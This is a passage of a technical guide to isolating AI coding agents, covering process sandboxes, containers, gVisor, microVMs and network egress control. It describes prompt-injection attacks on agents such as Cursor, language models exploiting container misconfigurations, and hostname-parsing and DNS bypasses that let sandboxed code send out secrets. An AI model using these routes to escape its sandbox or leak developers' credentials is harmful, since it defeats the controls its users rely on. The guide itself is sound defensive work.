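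A command's meaning can also depend on settings that aren't in its text. The Japanese technology site @IT describes such a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Cursor ran some commands built into the shell without asking for approval. An attacker could hide instructions in material the agent read and use those commands to change environment variables, so that a harmless command the developer approved later would run the attacker's code. The security company Pillar Security found that even an empty allowlist did not prevent this. Cursor rated the flaw high severity and fixed it in version 2.3, which asks for approval of anything it can't classify. Cursor now describes its allowlist as a best-effort measure.

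Pillar argues that the industry should abandon allowlists and let agents run commands freely, but only in an isolated environment. Requiring isolation is sound advice, but abandoning allowlists goes too far, because text rules can express distinctions that a process sandbox can't. To the kernel, a `git push` and a `git fetch` are both connections to the same host, whereas a harness can prompt the developer before the push. NVIDIA similarly regards command rules as a possible backup in case someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

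OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the technical limits on file and network access, from the approval policy, which determines when Codex has to ask for permission.

### Claude Code's local sandbox

Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, built on Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The sandbox is off by default, whereas Codex applies its sandbox automatically in its default permissions mode. As of late 2026, Claude Code's sandbox has these defaults when turned on.

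| Matter | Default | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Writing files | The project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer adds | Deny writes to particular paths |
| Reading files | Nearly the whole computer, including credential files | Block reads outside the working folders |
| Environment variables | Commands receive them | List the secret ones to remove or mask |
| Network | No direct access, and a proxy asks about each new domain | Refuse every domain that isn't on the allowlist |
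| Sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | Make Claude Code exit |
| Command fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside, usually after approval | Disable the retry |

Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so by default the hostile package in the earlier example could read the SSH key. When Anthropic introduced the sandbox in an October 2025 post, it claimed that a compromised Claude Code "can't steal your SSH keys". Under the current defaults, only the network rules would prevent that theft. If the developer has allowed GitHub so that the agent can push, the package may be able to send the key there. Anthropic now warns that allowing broad domains such as `github.com` can permit exfiltration.

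The 84% fall in permission prompts in Anthropic's internal usage comes from the same post and measures convenience. Claude Code can approve most sandboxed commands automatically, which would reduce prompts even if the sandbox were weak. The post doesn't include the number of attacks stopped, or the number of developers or commands behind the percentage.

The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. MCP servers, hooks (commands that the harness runs on certain events) and Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it. Blocking a file in the sandbox settings therefore does not stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it. A permission rule that denies reading the file is better, because Claude Code applies it to both the tool and the sandbox.

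A team can run all of Claude Code inside the same kind of sandbox by using a separate package that Anthropic calls the sandbox runtime. Anthropic says the shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for fully unattended runs. For sessions that skip all permission prompts, Anthropic requires a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime.

Claude Code can also mask a credential, which is a form of placeholder substitution. This requires an experimental setting that lets its proxy decrypt HTTPS. The proxy can re-sign most AWS requests, but not streaming uploads or signed URLs.

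Some masking defaults need care. If a developer doesn't name the hosts for a credential, the proxy will send it to every host on the allowlist. If the developer gives a pattern for finding a secret within a file and the pattern matches nothing, commands on Linux can read the real file. On macOS, Claude Code blocks masked files entirely, so a program that needs one will fail. Anthropic prevents repositories from adding their own masking rules, so a stranger can't use a project to control where the developer's secrets go.

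Compatibility problems can lead developers to weaken the sandbox. Programs that ignore the standard proxy settings can't connect even to an allowed host. In the running example, this may happen if the tests use Node's `fetch`. A developer could fix the error by exempting `npm test` from the sandbox, but the tests and the hostile package would then run with the developer's full access. Configuring Node to use the proxy is much safer.

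### NVIDIA's nine controls

NVIDIA's red team lists three mandatory controls and six recommended ones for coding agents. It says the mandatory controls prevent the most serious attacks that begin with indirect prompt injection.

| Control | Status | Purpose in the running task |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict network access to known destinations | Mandatory | Keeps source code and secrets from most outsiders |
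| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | Protects shell start-up files and programs the developer runs later |
| Block writes to agent configuration files everywhere | Mandatory | Stops code from adding hooks or tool servers that run outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | Hides SSH keys and other projects |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Covers hooks, tool servers and extensions |
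| Use a separate kernel | Recommended | Limits the effect of a kernel flaw |
| Ask again each time an action would break the isolation rules | Recommended | Prevents one approval from covering later, different requests |
| Use secret injection | Recommended | Keeps the four tokens from the agent |
| Manage the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Stops code and secrets from building up between tasks |

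The mandatory list prioritizes limits on where code can send data and what it can change. That order makes sense for a team starting from nothing, because blocking unknown destinations protects every secret on the machine, including those the team has forgotten.

It is less convincing for the running task, because the repository host has to be on the allowlist and the TanStack malware showed that attackers can use such a host to send data out. A team that lets an agent push code should therefore also require secret injection and the block on outside reads.

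Claude Code's sandbox nearly meets the mandatory controls for shell commands, but by default it falls short of several recommendations. Commands can read most files on the computer and any secrets in their environment variables. Hooks and tool servers run outside the sandbox, and everything shares the host's kernel. An approved domain also stays accessible for the rest of the session.

NVIDIA also suggests dividing actions into tiers. The organisation first blocks access to its most sensitive files, and developers cannot override this. The agent can read and write freely inside the workspace, except for configuration files. The organisation then permits a few specific exceptions, such as reading one deploy key, and the developer decides on anything else case by case. Exceptions for keys deserve scrutiny because they in effect deliver a secret to the agent.

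### What a process sandbox leaves exposed

Processes on the host share its kernel, so a kernel flaw could let generated code bypass every rule described above. A virtual machine or another barrier between the code and that kernel protects against this.

Secrets in the home folder are easier to protect. The sandbox should refuse reads outside the workspace, with exceptions for the tools the task needs. Running the agent under a separate user account adds a second barrier because ordinary file permissions then apply as well. Neither measure protects a `.env` file inside the project, so the developer has to move it elsewhere or block it by name.

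*Sockets to privileged services.* A Unix socket lets a program send requests to another program on the same machine. The receiving program may run outside the sandbox with far more privileges. For example, access to Docker's socket effectively gives code control of the host, because Docker can start a container with access to any of the host's files. Code may also be able to use D-Bus, the message system on Linux desktops, to start commands outside the sandbox.

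The best defence is to leave such sockets out of the sandbox. Bubblewrap can do this for many of them by hiding the socket's file. On Linux, Claude Code can also block Unix sockets with a seccomp filter, but installing the filter is optional. Landlock can restrict connections to sockets that appear as files only from the ninth version of its interface, so older kernels need another method.

An agent that has to build containers needs its own Docker engine. Docker Sandboxes provides one inside each microVM, as Docker's *Isolation layers* explains. With Claude Code's local sandbox, developers usually exempt Docker commands instead, and Anthropic warns that this gives those commands the developer's full access. A command such as `docker compose` also reads its configuration from a project file, which the agent may have edited.

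*Silent fallback.* A developer may believe that a sandbox is running when it isn't. If bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code's default is to run commands without it. An approval rule can have a similar effect, because a rule that permits a command also permits Claude to retry it outside the sandbox. These settings prevent both:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
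    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The developer should save them in their own settings or the organisation's, and check for any commands that someone has exempted by name.

Landlock has a similar problem. Salaün encourages programs to apply whatever restrictions the kernel supports and continue without the rest. That is reasonable for a photo viewer that uses Landlock as extra protection against its own bugs, but a launcher for untrusted code should not start if a rule it depends on is unavailable.

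Even a sandbox that starts correctly may not enforce its rules. GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing* describes a bug that could leave the network open when the policy listed no allowed domains, which a developer would expect to be the strictest setting. Anthropic fixed it in version 0.0.16. A developer can quickly test a sandbox by asking the agent to create a file in the home folder or contact an unlisted host, and checking that the attempt fails. With Claude Code, Claude has to run the command, because commands the developer types at the shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox.

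### Files that run later, outside the sandbox

The agent has to be able to change the project's files, which other programs on the developer's machine trust. Code in the sandbox can therefore write a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later runs with the developer's full access. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that researchers found weaknesses of this kind in four popular coding tools, and that three vendors have issued fixes.

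Docker lists the kinds of file to watch:

- Git hooks, which run when the developer commits or pushes
- Build files, such as the scripts in `package.json`
- Editor settings that start tasks when someone opens the project
- Configuration for coding agents, which can define hooks and start-up commands
- CI configuration, which runs on another machine after a push

Git hooks are especially easy to overlook because they are in the `.git` folder and don't appear in the output of `git status` or `git diff`.

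A sandbox can make some of these files read-only without interfering with the agent's work. Claude Code blocks writes to Git hooks, editor settings, shell start-up files and most of its own configuration, and a developer can't exempt one of these paths without turning off file isolation altogether. On Linux, the sandbox runtime builds its list of blocked project files when it starts, so it doesn't protect a repository that the agent creates or clones during the session. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each write as it happens, so it protects new repositories too.

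Read-only rules can't solve the problem for build scripts and tests, because the agent may need to change them to fix a bug. The developer can instead keep the agent's working copy separate. In Docker's clone mode, the agent works on a private copy inside the microVM, and its changes reach the developer's copy only when the developer fetches them. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including an untracked `.env` file.

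A team without Docker Sandboxes can do much the same by giving the agent a fresh clone and fetching the finished branch from the repository host. Git does not transfer hooks with a branch, so a hook planted in the agent's clone stays there. But the branch does include any build scripts, editor settings and agent configuration that the agent has committed.

Docker advises treating these files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. For the running task, the developer should read the changes on the repository host's website before opening the branch in an editor, and look first at any file that can start a program. If they rerun the tests before finishing the review, they should do so in a sandbox.

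## Containers, user-space kernels and microVMs

Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, as process sandboxes do, so a kernel flaw can defeat them too. gVisor and microVMs reduce this risk by putting a second kernel between the code and the host.

A single system call shows the difference. Suppose the test suite has opened `fixtures/cards.json`, a file of invented card numbers, and now makes a call to read the first 4,096 bytes.

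### The call in an ordinary container

A container is a group of ordinary processes with their own namespaces and file tree, which comes from a packaged image. Control groups, another kernel feature, limit the memory and processor time the processes can use. An engine such as Docker manages the images and containers, and a smaller program, usually runc, sets up each container and starts its first process.

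When the test suite calls `read`, the processor switches to the host's kernel, where a seccomp filter checks that the call is permitted. The kernel finds the open file and looks for its contents in the page cache, which holds recently used file data in memory. If they aren't there, it fetches them from the disk. It then copies the bytes to the test suite. Apart from the filter check, the kernel handles a `read` from any program on the host the same way.

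An attacker who controls the test suite needs a flaw either in a part of the host kernel that the filter leaves open or in the software that sets up the container. The filter can't close off much of the kernel without breaking programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) cites research which found that a typical Ubuntu installation needed 224 different system calls. An agent may install and run almost anything a project needs, so nobody can write a much shorter list of allowed calls in advance.

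### The call under gVisor

gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google that can take runc's place under Docker. Its main component, the Sentry, does a kernel's job but runs on the host as an ordinary program. The Sentry reimplements Linux's system calls, file systems and networking in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors.

1. The test suite calls `read`, and gVisor intercepts the call before the host's kernel can serve it. By default it uses seccomp to divert calls to the Sentry, instead of using it only to refuse them.
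2. The Sentry finds the file in its own table of open files. A helper process called the Gofer, which manages the container's files, gave the Sentry access to this one when the test suite opened it.
3. The Sentry makes its own `read` call to the host's kernel. It never passes the test suite's call through.
4. The Sentry copies the bytes to the test suite, which carries on.

Many system calls don't reach the host. For example, when a process requests its own ID, the Sentry returns it from an internal list of processes, according to gVisor's introduction for security researchers.

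To take over the host, an attacker has to exploit the Sentry first and then a flaw in the host's kernel that the Sentry can reach. The Sentry runs in its own strict process sandbox. According to gVisor's *Security Model*, it normally can't open files or create network sockets on the host, although some settings relax this. The Sentry also shares no code with Linux, so the same flaw is unlikely to exist in both kernels. The drawback is that programs can't use kernel features the Sentry lacks.

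### The call in a microVM

A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel, which the processor's virtualisation hardware isolates from the host. On a Linux host, a part of the kernel called KVM controls that hardware. A separate program, the virtual machine monitor, emulates the machine's devices. Amazon built Firecracker as a very small monitor for Lambda, its service for running customers' short programs.

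1. The test suite calls `read`, and the guest kernel serves it. If the data is in the guest's page cache, the call ends there.
2. Otherwise, the guest kernel works out which disk blocks hold the data and requests them from a virtual disk.
3. The request makes the processor leave the virtual machine, and KVM notifies Firecracker.
4. Firecracker reads the blocks from a disk image on the host and places them in the guest's memory.
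5. The guest kernel copies the bytes to the test suite.

The host therefore handles a request for numbered blocks, with no file name or path. Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared host folders because file systems are large and complex, and a virtual disk prevents the guest from reaching much of that code. A product that shares a live project folder with its microVM loses some of this protection.

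Firecracker's design assumes that an attacker may already control the guest kernel. To escape the virtual machine, the attacker needs a flaw in KVM or in Firecracker's emulated devices. In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, a general-purpose virtual machine monitor, had more than 1.4 million. Firecracker emulated a disk, a network card, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller, compared with more than 40 devices in QEMU.

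An attacker who took over Firecracker would still be inside its "jailer", a process sandbox that permitted only 24 system calls and 30 device-control operations. The jailer would not stop an attacker who exploited a flaw in KVM, because KVM is part of the host's kernel.

Kata Containers applies the same idea to existing container tools by running each container, or each small group that Kubernetes treats as a unit, in a lightweight virtual machine. A team can keep its container images and change only the component that starts them.

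### Hardening a container, option by option

A team that stays with ordinary containers can still remove much of what Docker allows by default. This command would run the tests from the running task:

```
docker run --rm \
    --user 1000:1000 \
    --cap-drop ALL \
    --security-opt no-new-privileges \
    --read-only \
    --tmpfs /tmp:size=512m \
    --memory 4g --cpus 2 --pids-limit 256 \
    --network none \
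    --mount type=bind,src=/srv/task-1842/shop,dst=/work \
    --mount type=bind,src=/srv/task-1842/proxy.sock,dst=/run/proxy.sock \
    --workdir /work \
    registry.example/node-tests:22 \
    npm test
```

| Option | Effect | What may stop working |
|---|---|---|
| `--user` | Runs the tests as an ordinary user instead of root, the administrator | Writing to the project, if that user doesn't own the folder |
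| `--cap-drop ALL` | Removes capabilities, the separate powers that together make up root's authority | Installing system packages |
| `no-new-privileges` | Stops a program from gaining rights when it starts another | `sudo` |
| `--read-only` | Prevents changes to the image's files | Programs that keep a cache in the home folder |
| `--tmpfs` | Provides a temporary folder in memory, which disappears with the container | Builds that need more than 512 MB of temporary space |
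| `--memory`, `--cpus`, `--pids-limit` | Stop a runaway program from exhausting the host | Tests that need more than the limits |
| `--network none` | Blocks direct connections and name lookups | Every remote request that doesn't go through the proxy |

Root inside a container normally has the same user ID as root on the host. Docker withholds some of root's powers, but code that escapes the container may have administrator rights on the host. A user namespace can reduce this risk by mapping the container's root to an unprivileged host account. In rootless mode, the container engine also runs without administrator rights.

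With the network off, the container's only route out is the second mount, which is the socket of the credential proxy running on the host. Anthropic describes this arrangement for Claude Code. Programs that expect a proxy at a network address need a small relay inside the container to forward a local port to the socket.

Podala Narasimha gives a similar configuration for Kubernetes. It also limits temporary disk space and identifies the image by a hash, so that nobody can substitute another image under the same name. It stops Kubernetes from placing its usual token in the container, because generated code could use that token to call the cluster's API. It uses gVisor as the runtime because none of the other settings gives the code its own kernel.

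### Flaws in the runtime and the kernel

In November 2025, runc's maintainers disclosed three high-severity flaws that show the limits of container hardening (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881). An attacker could use any of them to misdirect runc during container setup and make protected kernel settings writable. *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) explains that the attacker could then crash the host or fully escape the container.

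The attacks required a container with custom mounts, such as one from a malicious image. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities a technical overview* (2025) concludes that the risk is much lower for organisations that run only vetted images. Vetting protects the running task when the team supplies its image, but not when the agent builds images, because a Dockerfile (an image's build script) can also request custom mounts. The agent may have written that Dockerfile or found it in a stranger's repository.

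Running as a non-root user, or in a suitable user namespace, blocked two of the three runc flaws. Rootless mode blocked most of the third. AppArmor and SELinux, which add system-wide access rules to Linux, could not stop the full version of the third flaw. Upgrading runc to 1.2.8, 1.3.3, 1.4.0-rc.3 or a later release fixes the flaws. Linux distributions may instead add the fix to older versions, so an administrator should also check the distribution's notice, such as Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025).

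These options would have done little against CVE-2026-31431, a Linux kernel flaw that researchers disclosed on 29 April 2026 under the name Copy Fail. It let an unprivileged program alter the page cache through the kernel's encryption interface. The host and all its containers share that cache, so a program in one container could change what the others read from a file. Docker (2026) states that the attack needed no privileges beyond those of a default container. A read-only root doesn't help either, because the flaw changes the copy in memory, not the file on disk.

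The flaw affected kernels going back to 2017, and a working exploit was public before many distributions had a patch. According to Wiz's *CVE-2026-31431*, attackers used the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May. On 27 May, Ubuntu still had no kernel fix.

Docker 29.4.2 tried to block containers' access to the faulty interface with seccomp, but an older system call could still reach it. That call passes its arguments by reference, which a seccomp filter can't follow, so Docker blocked the call completely. As a result, many 32-bit programs lost network access.

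Version 29.4.3 restored the call and added AppArmor and SELinux rules that apply when the kernel creates the connection, whichever call requested it. The older route stayed open on hosts with neither system active. Docker stresses that only a kernel update removes the flaw.

A second kernel would probably have contained this attack. gVisor doesn't pass system calls through to the host, so code running under it could not have used the host's encryption interface directly. In a microVM, the code might have corrupted the guest's page cache and become root there, but a Firecracker guest's page cache is separate from the host's.

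Attackers also benefit from ordinary configuration mistakes. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, to show that language models can exploit weaknesses deliberately left in containers. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that every success relied on a known misconfiguration or a published flaw.

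### What a second kernel costs

| Design | Start-up | Extra memory | Work that slows down most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary container | Fastest, because no other kernel has to start | Very little | Almost none |
| gVisor | Close to that of an ordinary process, according to the project | The Sentry and the Gofer | File and network operations |
| Firecracker (2020 figures) | Under 125 milliseconds to boot | Under 5 MB for the monitor, plus whatever the guest kernel uses | Large numbers of disk operations |

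gVisor's cost depends on how often a program calls the kernel. Calculations in memory run at normal speed, but each intercepted call takes longer. gVisor (2021) published measurements from the financial-technology company Ant, where entering and leaving the Sentry took about 800 nanoseconds, compared with about 70 for a native call. At those rates, a test run that makes a million system calls would take about 0.7 seconds longer, plus any extra time the Sentry spends serving them.

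A more recent paper, *Caging the Agents* (2026), reports the overhead of running healthcare agents under gVisor. Opening a network connection took 2 to 5 milliseconds longer, and sequential file reads took 20% to 40% longer. The paper describes this as acceptable because a model call takes between half a second and three seconds. That holds for agents that mostly call a model. Slower file access may affect a coding agent more, because installing packages can involve thousands of small files.

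Databases perform worst under gVisor. *Questions about gVisor's performance*, a discussion on the project's mailing list, singles out Redis, an in-memory database that spends nearly all its processor time on network traffic. A team that runs a temporary database beside its tests should measure the effect before choosing gVisor, because the project's published benchmarks can't replace that measurement. *Unable to reproduce gVisor Performance Guide fio results* (Junior, August 2026) reports different numbers, and Zach Koopmans of gVisor replied that the guide was about six years old and predated the current, faster method of intercepting system calls.

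Firecracker's best-known figures are just as old. The 125-millisecond boot time is for a stripped-down kernel, and Ubuntu's standard kernel took 900 milliseconds longer in the same test. The memory figure excludes the memory allocated to the guest, which must also hold the guest's kernel and cache. Disk access was the weak point. A guest managed about 13,000 small reads per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000, because Firecracker handled them one at a time. Agache and colleagues expected to fix this, so the disk figure may no longer hold.

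Amazon considered even 125 milliseconds too slow for some requests, so Lambda kept a few microVMs running in advance. A standard result from queueing theory gives the average number it needs:

*pool size* = *machines needed per second* × *seconds to create one*

If the pool must supply eight new machines per second and each takes 0.125 seconds to boot, it needs one spare machine. For an agent, booting the kernel is often quicker than the rest of the setup. If installing the project's packages takes 20 seconds, the same demand requires 160 spare machines.

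*Readie* (2026) addresses this delay with memory snapshots that already have the packages and data loaded. For each script, it chooses the smallest snapshot that contains most of what the script needs, then clones an isolated container from it. In tests on 15,000 scripts, this shortened both start-up and total running time. A team has to take snapshots before any secret enters memory, or every clone will contain a copy of the secret.

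*Airlock (2026)*, a sandbox for agents, provides one of the few recent measurements on complete tasks. Its researchers ran each task six times in each configuration. An average local command took 1.28 seconds inside the sandbox and 1.04 seconds outside, an increase of 23%. Disk-heavy tasks showed no change, memory-heavy tasks slowed by 20% and network-heavy tasks by 39%. The researchers suspect the network slowdown is partly due to the slower channel that carries data in and out of the sandbox.

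A developer waiting for the agent might hardly notice the delay from sandboxing. Local work took 0.43 seconds longer per step, while the model took more than six seconds per step. The model also happened to respond 0.34 seconds faster in the sandboxed runs, which offset most of the added delay.

For a company that runs thousands of agents, the memory that sandboxes use is likely to cost more than the speed they lose. *TideSand* (2026) measured agents' sandboxes and found that they use the processor in bursts but keep their memory in between, for instance while they wait for the model. gVisor can return unused memory to the host as it runs. A virtual machine usually reserves a fixed amount, although the host can assign its guests more memory in total than it has. Amazon did this with Firecracker in production, at ratios of up to ten to one.

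### What a separate kernel does not protect

Generated code can read any folder that the team mounts in its sandbox, whichever kernel handles the request. A read-only mount prevents changes but still exposes any `.env` file in the folder. Anthropic suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. If the agent has to write files, the team can use an overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone accepts or discards them.

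Convenient defaults can also give a sandbox too much access. gVisor's command for quick trials lets the sandbox read the host's entire file system. When run under Docker, gVisor exposes only the folders named in the container's configuration.

Access to the host's Docker socket is as dangerous under gVisor as in a process sandbox, because the code can use the socket to start another container without gVisor.

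The isolating software itself contains bugs, including KVM, the monitors and the Sentry. gVisor's developers point out that emulated devices can be more complicated than a simple system call. They also note that many monitors run on the host without a sandbox of their own, a problem that Firecracker's jailer addresses. With both designs, the operator has to update the isolating software as promptly as the host's kernel.

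*Processor side channels.* Programs on the same processor share caches and other internal parts. By timing its own operations, one program can sometimes work out what another is doing and recover data such as an encryption key. Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers published in 2018, are the best-known attacks of this kind. They exploit how the processor works, so a second kernel doesn't stop them, and gVisor leaves the defence to the host and the hardware.

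Agache and colleagues advise operators to enable the host kernel's protections and turn off simultaneous multithreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core. They also advise against merging identical memory pages or sharing files between virtual machines, because either can create a timing signal. This advice conflicts with efforts to save memory. *TideSand* describes AgentZip, a system that compresses data repeated across sandboxes. Operators should check whether such methods create a new timing signal before using them for different customers.

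Side channels matter most to a service that runs code from many customers on one machine. They are a low priority for the developer in the running task, because a hostile package has easier ways to steal data. A developer who handles unusually valuable keys can run the agent on a separate computer.

*Credentials inside the sandbox.* A virtual machine doesn't hide a token from the code running in it, as the AgentCore flaws showed.

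### Should microVMs be the default?

*Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a design that gives each job its own Firecracker microVM, on the grounds that hardware virtualisation with few emulated devices is the strongest isolation that still starts fast enough for every job. It also argues that microVMs give control over communication, because the host chooses which channels each guest gets. The Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox likewise recommends Kata Containers for highly untrusted code and for machines that several customers share.

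Compatibility is another advantage. A guest has a complete Linux kernel, so the team doesn't have to break programs by blocking risky kernel features they need. By 2020, Amazon had moved code from hundreds of thousands of Lambda customers to Firecracker, and Agache and colleagues found no software that failed, except where it needed particular hardware. This is good evidence of compatibility, but the isolation could still have undiscovered flaws.

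Products differ in how well they use this advantage. *SideKernel* (2026) compared five microVM sandboxes on macOS in 23 tests of everyday capabilities. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel each passed 19, while SmolVM, Microsandbox and Shuru each passed 12. The researchers built SideKernel themselves and caution that the result applies only to the problems they tested. Some of the other products serve a different purpose, such as letting programs create sandboxes automatically.

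The main practical argument against microVMs is that they need hardware virtualisation, which many rented cloud machines don't offer. gVisor's default mode doesn't need it. gVisor can also let code use graphics processors, which Firecracker didn't support in 2020. However, it does this by relaying operations to the host's drivers, which exposes more of the host.

gVisor's developers also reject the assumption that virtualisation is automatically safer, since much depends on the host code behind it. They are right that the label alone proves little, and no good comparison exists to settle the matter. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark.

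A defender of hardened containers could add that kernel escapes aren't the usual problem. The attacks in earlier sections mostly relied on tokens that the code could read or permissions it already had. Running the code in a container with no secrets and no direct network access would have prevented much of that harm. A microVM would not have prevented it if the developer's home folder and tokens were inside. A team with limited time should remove secrets and direct network access before working on stronger isolation.

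That argument is about order, and it doesn't justify keeping a shared kernel indefinitely. Copy Fail gave any program in a default container a way to affect the whole host, and some users waited weeks for a patch. For a coding agent that installs packages nobody has read, a microVM is the better default wherever the hardware supports it, because the measured delays are small compared with the time the model takes. Where virtualisation isn't available, gVisor is a sound choice if the project's tests run on it.

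An ordinary hardened container is reasonable when the machine around it is disposable and holds nothing else of value. A build service that creates a new virtual machine for each job meets that condition. Docker Desktop on a Mac meets it only partly, because all the developer's Linux containers normally share one virtual machine. The virtual machine protects macOS from a Linux kernel flaw, but code that exploited its kernel could reach the files and secrets of every other project running there.

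## Controlling what leaves the sandbox

A second kernel protects the host, but it doesn't stop generated code from sending data over the network. In the running task, a hostile package in a well-built microVM can still read the private source code and any secret the team had to deliver, such as the payment test key. If the microVM has an open internet connection, the package can send them to an attacker.

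The package can use injected credentials to fetch data, so secret injection alone doesn't prevent leaks. If the package requests the project's history from the repository host, the credential proxy attaches the read token, and the host returns the history in readable form. Egress control limits where the package can send it.

### One way out

Many teams start by setting `HTTPS_PROXY`, an environment variable that specifies a proxy for encrypted web traffic. Some programs ignore such settings by default, and a hostile package can ignore them on purpose. If the sandbox also has an ordinary internet connection, the package can connect directly and bypass the proxy's allowlist.

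A network rule covers every program, because the kernel or the virtual machine enforces it. The sandbox gets no route to the internet, only a channel to the proxy. The earlier examples did this with an empty network namespace and with Docker's `--network none`. For microVMs, Anthropic describes a guest that has no external network interface and reaches a proxy on the host through a virtual socket. On cloud machines, a team can put its sandboxes in a private network without an internet gateway and set the provider's firewall to allow outgoing traffic only to the proxy.

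The rule should also limit connections within the local machine. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks coding agents' system calls, permits connections to the proxy and to the machine's own loopback address. The paper reasons that loopback traffic never leaves the development environment, but this protects the data only if no other local service forwards it outside. *Aegis OS* (2026) describes a stricter rule for macOS, where the kernel permits connections only to the proxy's port. A program that tries to bypass the proxy gets an "Operation not permitted" error.

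When several sandboxes share a host, the proxy has to identify which one sent each request. On Linux, a sandbox under Aegis OS may be able to see other sandboxes' sockets. Every connection therefore has to present a random token that belongs to one sandbox, so that code can't use another agent's network permissions.

A sandbox also needs to control traffic other than web requests. According to Docker's *Local policy*, Docker Sandboxes blocks UDP, which video calls and many DNS lookups use, and ICMP, which carries network diagnostics such as ping. Developers can't unblock these, but they can permit other connections, such as SSH, by address and port. A team that writes its own firewall rules should check that the rules cover both IPv4 and IPv6, since a machine may have both.

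### Checking the hostname

The proxy compares the host in each request with an allowlist and refuses any host that isn't on it. For the running task, the list needs `git.example`, `packages.example`, `api.payments.example` and the model provider's API. The comparison is harder to get right than it sounds, and Anthropic's products have had at least three flaws in checks of this kind.

One flaw was in the tool that Claude Code uses to fetch web pages. The tool compared only the start of a domain name with its list of trusted domains, according to *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), an entry in OSV's public database of software flaws. An attacker could register a domain that began with a trusted name, and the tool would contact it automatically.

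The other two were in Claude Code's network sandbox. The first was the bug described earlier, which could leave the network open when the policy listed no allowed domains. Anthropic released a fix on 26 November 2025. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* explains that an empty policy blocks everything in Vercel's sandboxes.

The second sandbox flaw arose because the filter and the operating system parsed the same hostname differently. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports that Aonan Guan, who also found leaks in pipeline agents, could craft a hostname that the filter treated as ending in an approved domain. The operating system stopped reading the name earlier and connected to the attacker's server. Lyons (2026) writes in *Even Claude agrees*, a report for The Register, that one of the two sandbox flaws let an attacker send credentials, source code or other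 private data to any server on the internet.

Anthropic says its own team found the second flaw and fixed it in version 2.1.88, released on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported it. Guan dates the fix to version 2.1.90 and objects that Anthropic gave the flaw no CVE number and did not mention it in the release notes. He also objects that the CVE for the first flaw names only the sandbox runtime, a library that most Claude Code users have never heard of.

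These complaints are fair regardless of who found the second flaw first. A team that doesn't know that its network rules stopped working has no reason to check its logs or replace its secrets.

To avoid such flaws, a proxy should reject names that contain characters no hostname can have, convert the rest to one standard form and match the whole name. It should then connect using that same form, so it contacts the host it checked.

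### Checking the address

An approved domain name can resolve to a forbidden address, because whoever controls the domain's DNS records can point it anywhere, including at the metadata service that provides a cloud role's credentials. The sandbox may have no route to that service, but a proxy running on a cloud machine usually does. If the proxy forwarded the request, it could act as a confused deputy and return its own machine's credentials to the generated code.

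*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes a check that prevents this. The software looks up all of a hostname's addresses once and refuses loopback, private and metadata addresses unless the policy permits them. It then connects only to the addresses it has checked. Otherwise, a DNS server could return a harmless address for the check and a different one for the connection.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for testing coding agents. Its proxy also rejects approved domain names that resolve to internal addresses. Firewall rules prevent the proxy itself from reaching its host machine or private networks, which limits what an attacker could do after taking it over.

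This attack is unlikely with the four hosts in the running task, because the attacker would have to control one of their DNS records. It becomes more likely when the allowlist contains wildcards or domains that a developer approved in a hurry.

Some firewalls also let a team allow a range of IP addresses instead of a hostname. Vercel warns that code can then reach any address in the range, and that this traffic bypasses both the hostname check and secret injection. These ranges should be as small as possible.

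### DNS lookups

To find a host's address, a program normally queries a DNS resolver, which can forward the query to the server responsible for the host's domain. If an attacker runs that server, a lookup for a name that contains a stolen key delivers the key to the attacker, even if the firewall would block the connection that normally follows.

Docker Sandboxes had this weakness from version 0.13.0 until Docker fixed it in version 0.33.0. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), the product applied its allowlist to web traffic but not to DNS, so the sandbox's DNS server forwarded queries for any name to the host's resolver. Docker published the flaw on 18 June 2026 and scored its severity at 5.7 out of 10. CISA added an assessment the same day that recorded no exploitation.

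Limiting the number of DNS lookups slows the theft of large files but doesn't protect a key. Suppose each lookup can carry 100 bytes and the team permits 1,000 lookups an hour. Copying a 5 MB repository would take 50,000 lookups, or 50 hours. But a 40-character key fits in a single lookup, because a DNS name can have up to 253 characters.

NVIDIA recommends limiting sandboxes to designated, trusted resolvers. This stops code from contacting an attacker's resolver directly, but a trusted resolver will still forward queries for the attacker's domain, as the host's resolver did in Docker's case. The resolver must therefore also refuse queries for names that aren't on the allowlist.

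Leaving DNS out of the sandbox entirely is simpler. A program that uses a web proxy can send the proxy a hostname to look up. The proxy must check the allowlist before looking up the name, because otherwise the lookup could carry the data out. If some programs need to look up addresses themselves, the team can provide a resolver that answers only for approved names.

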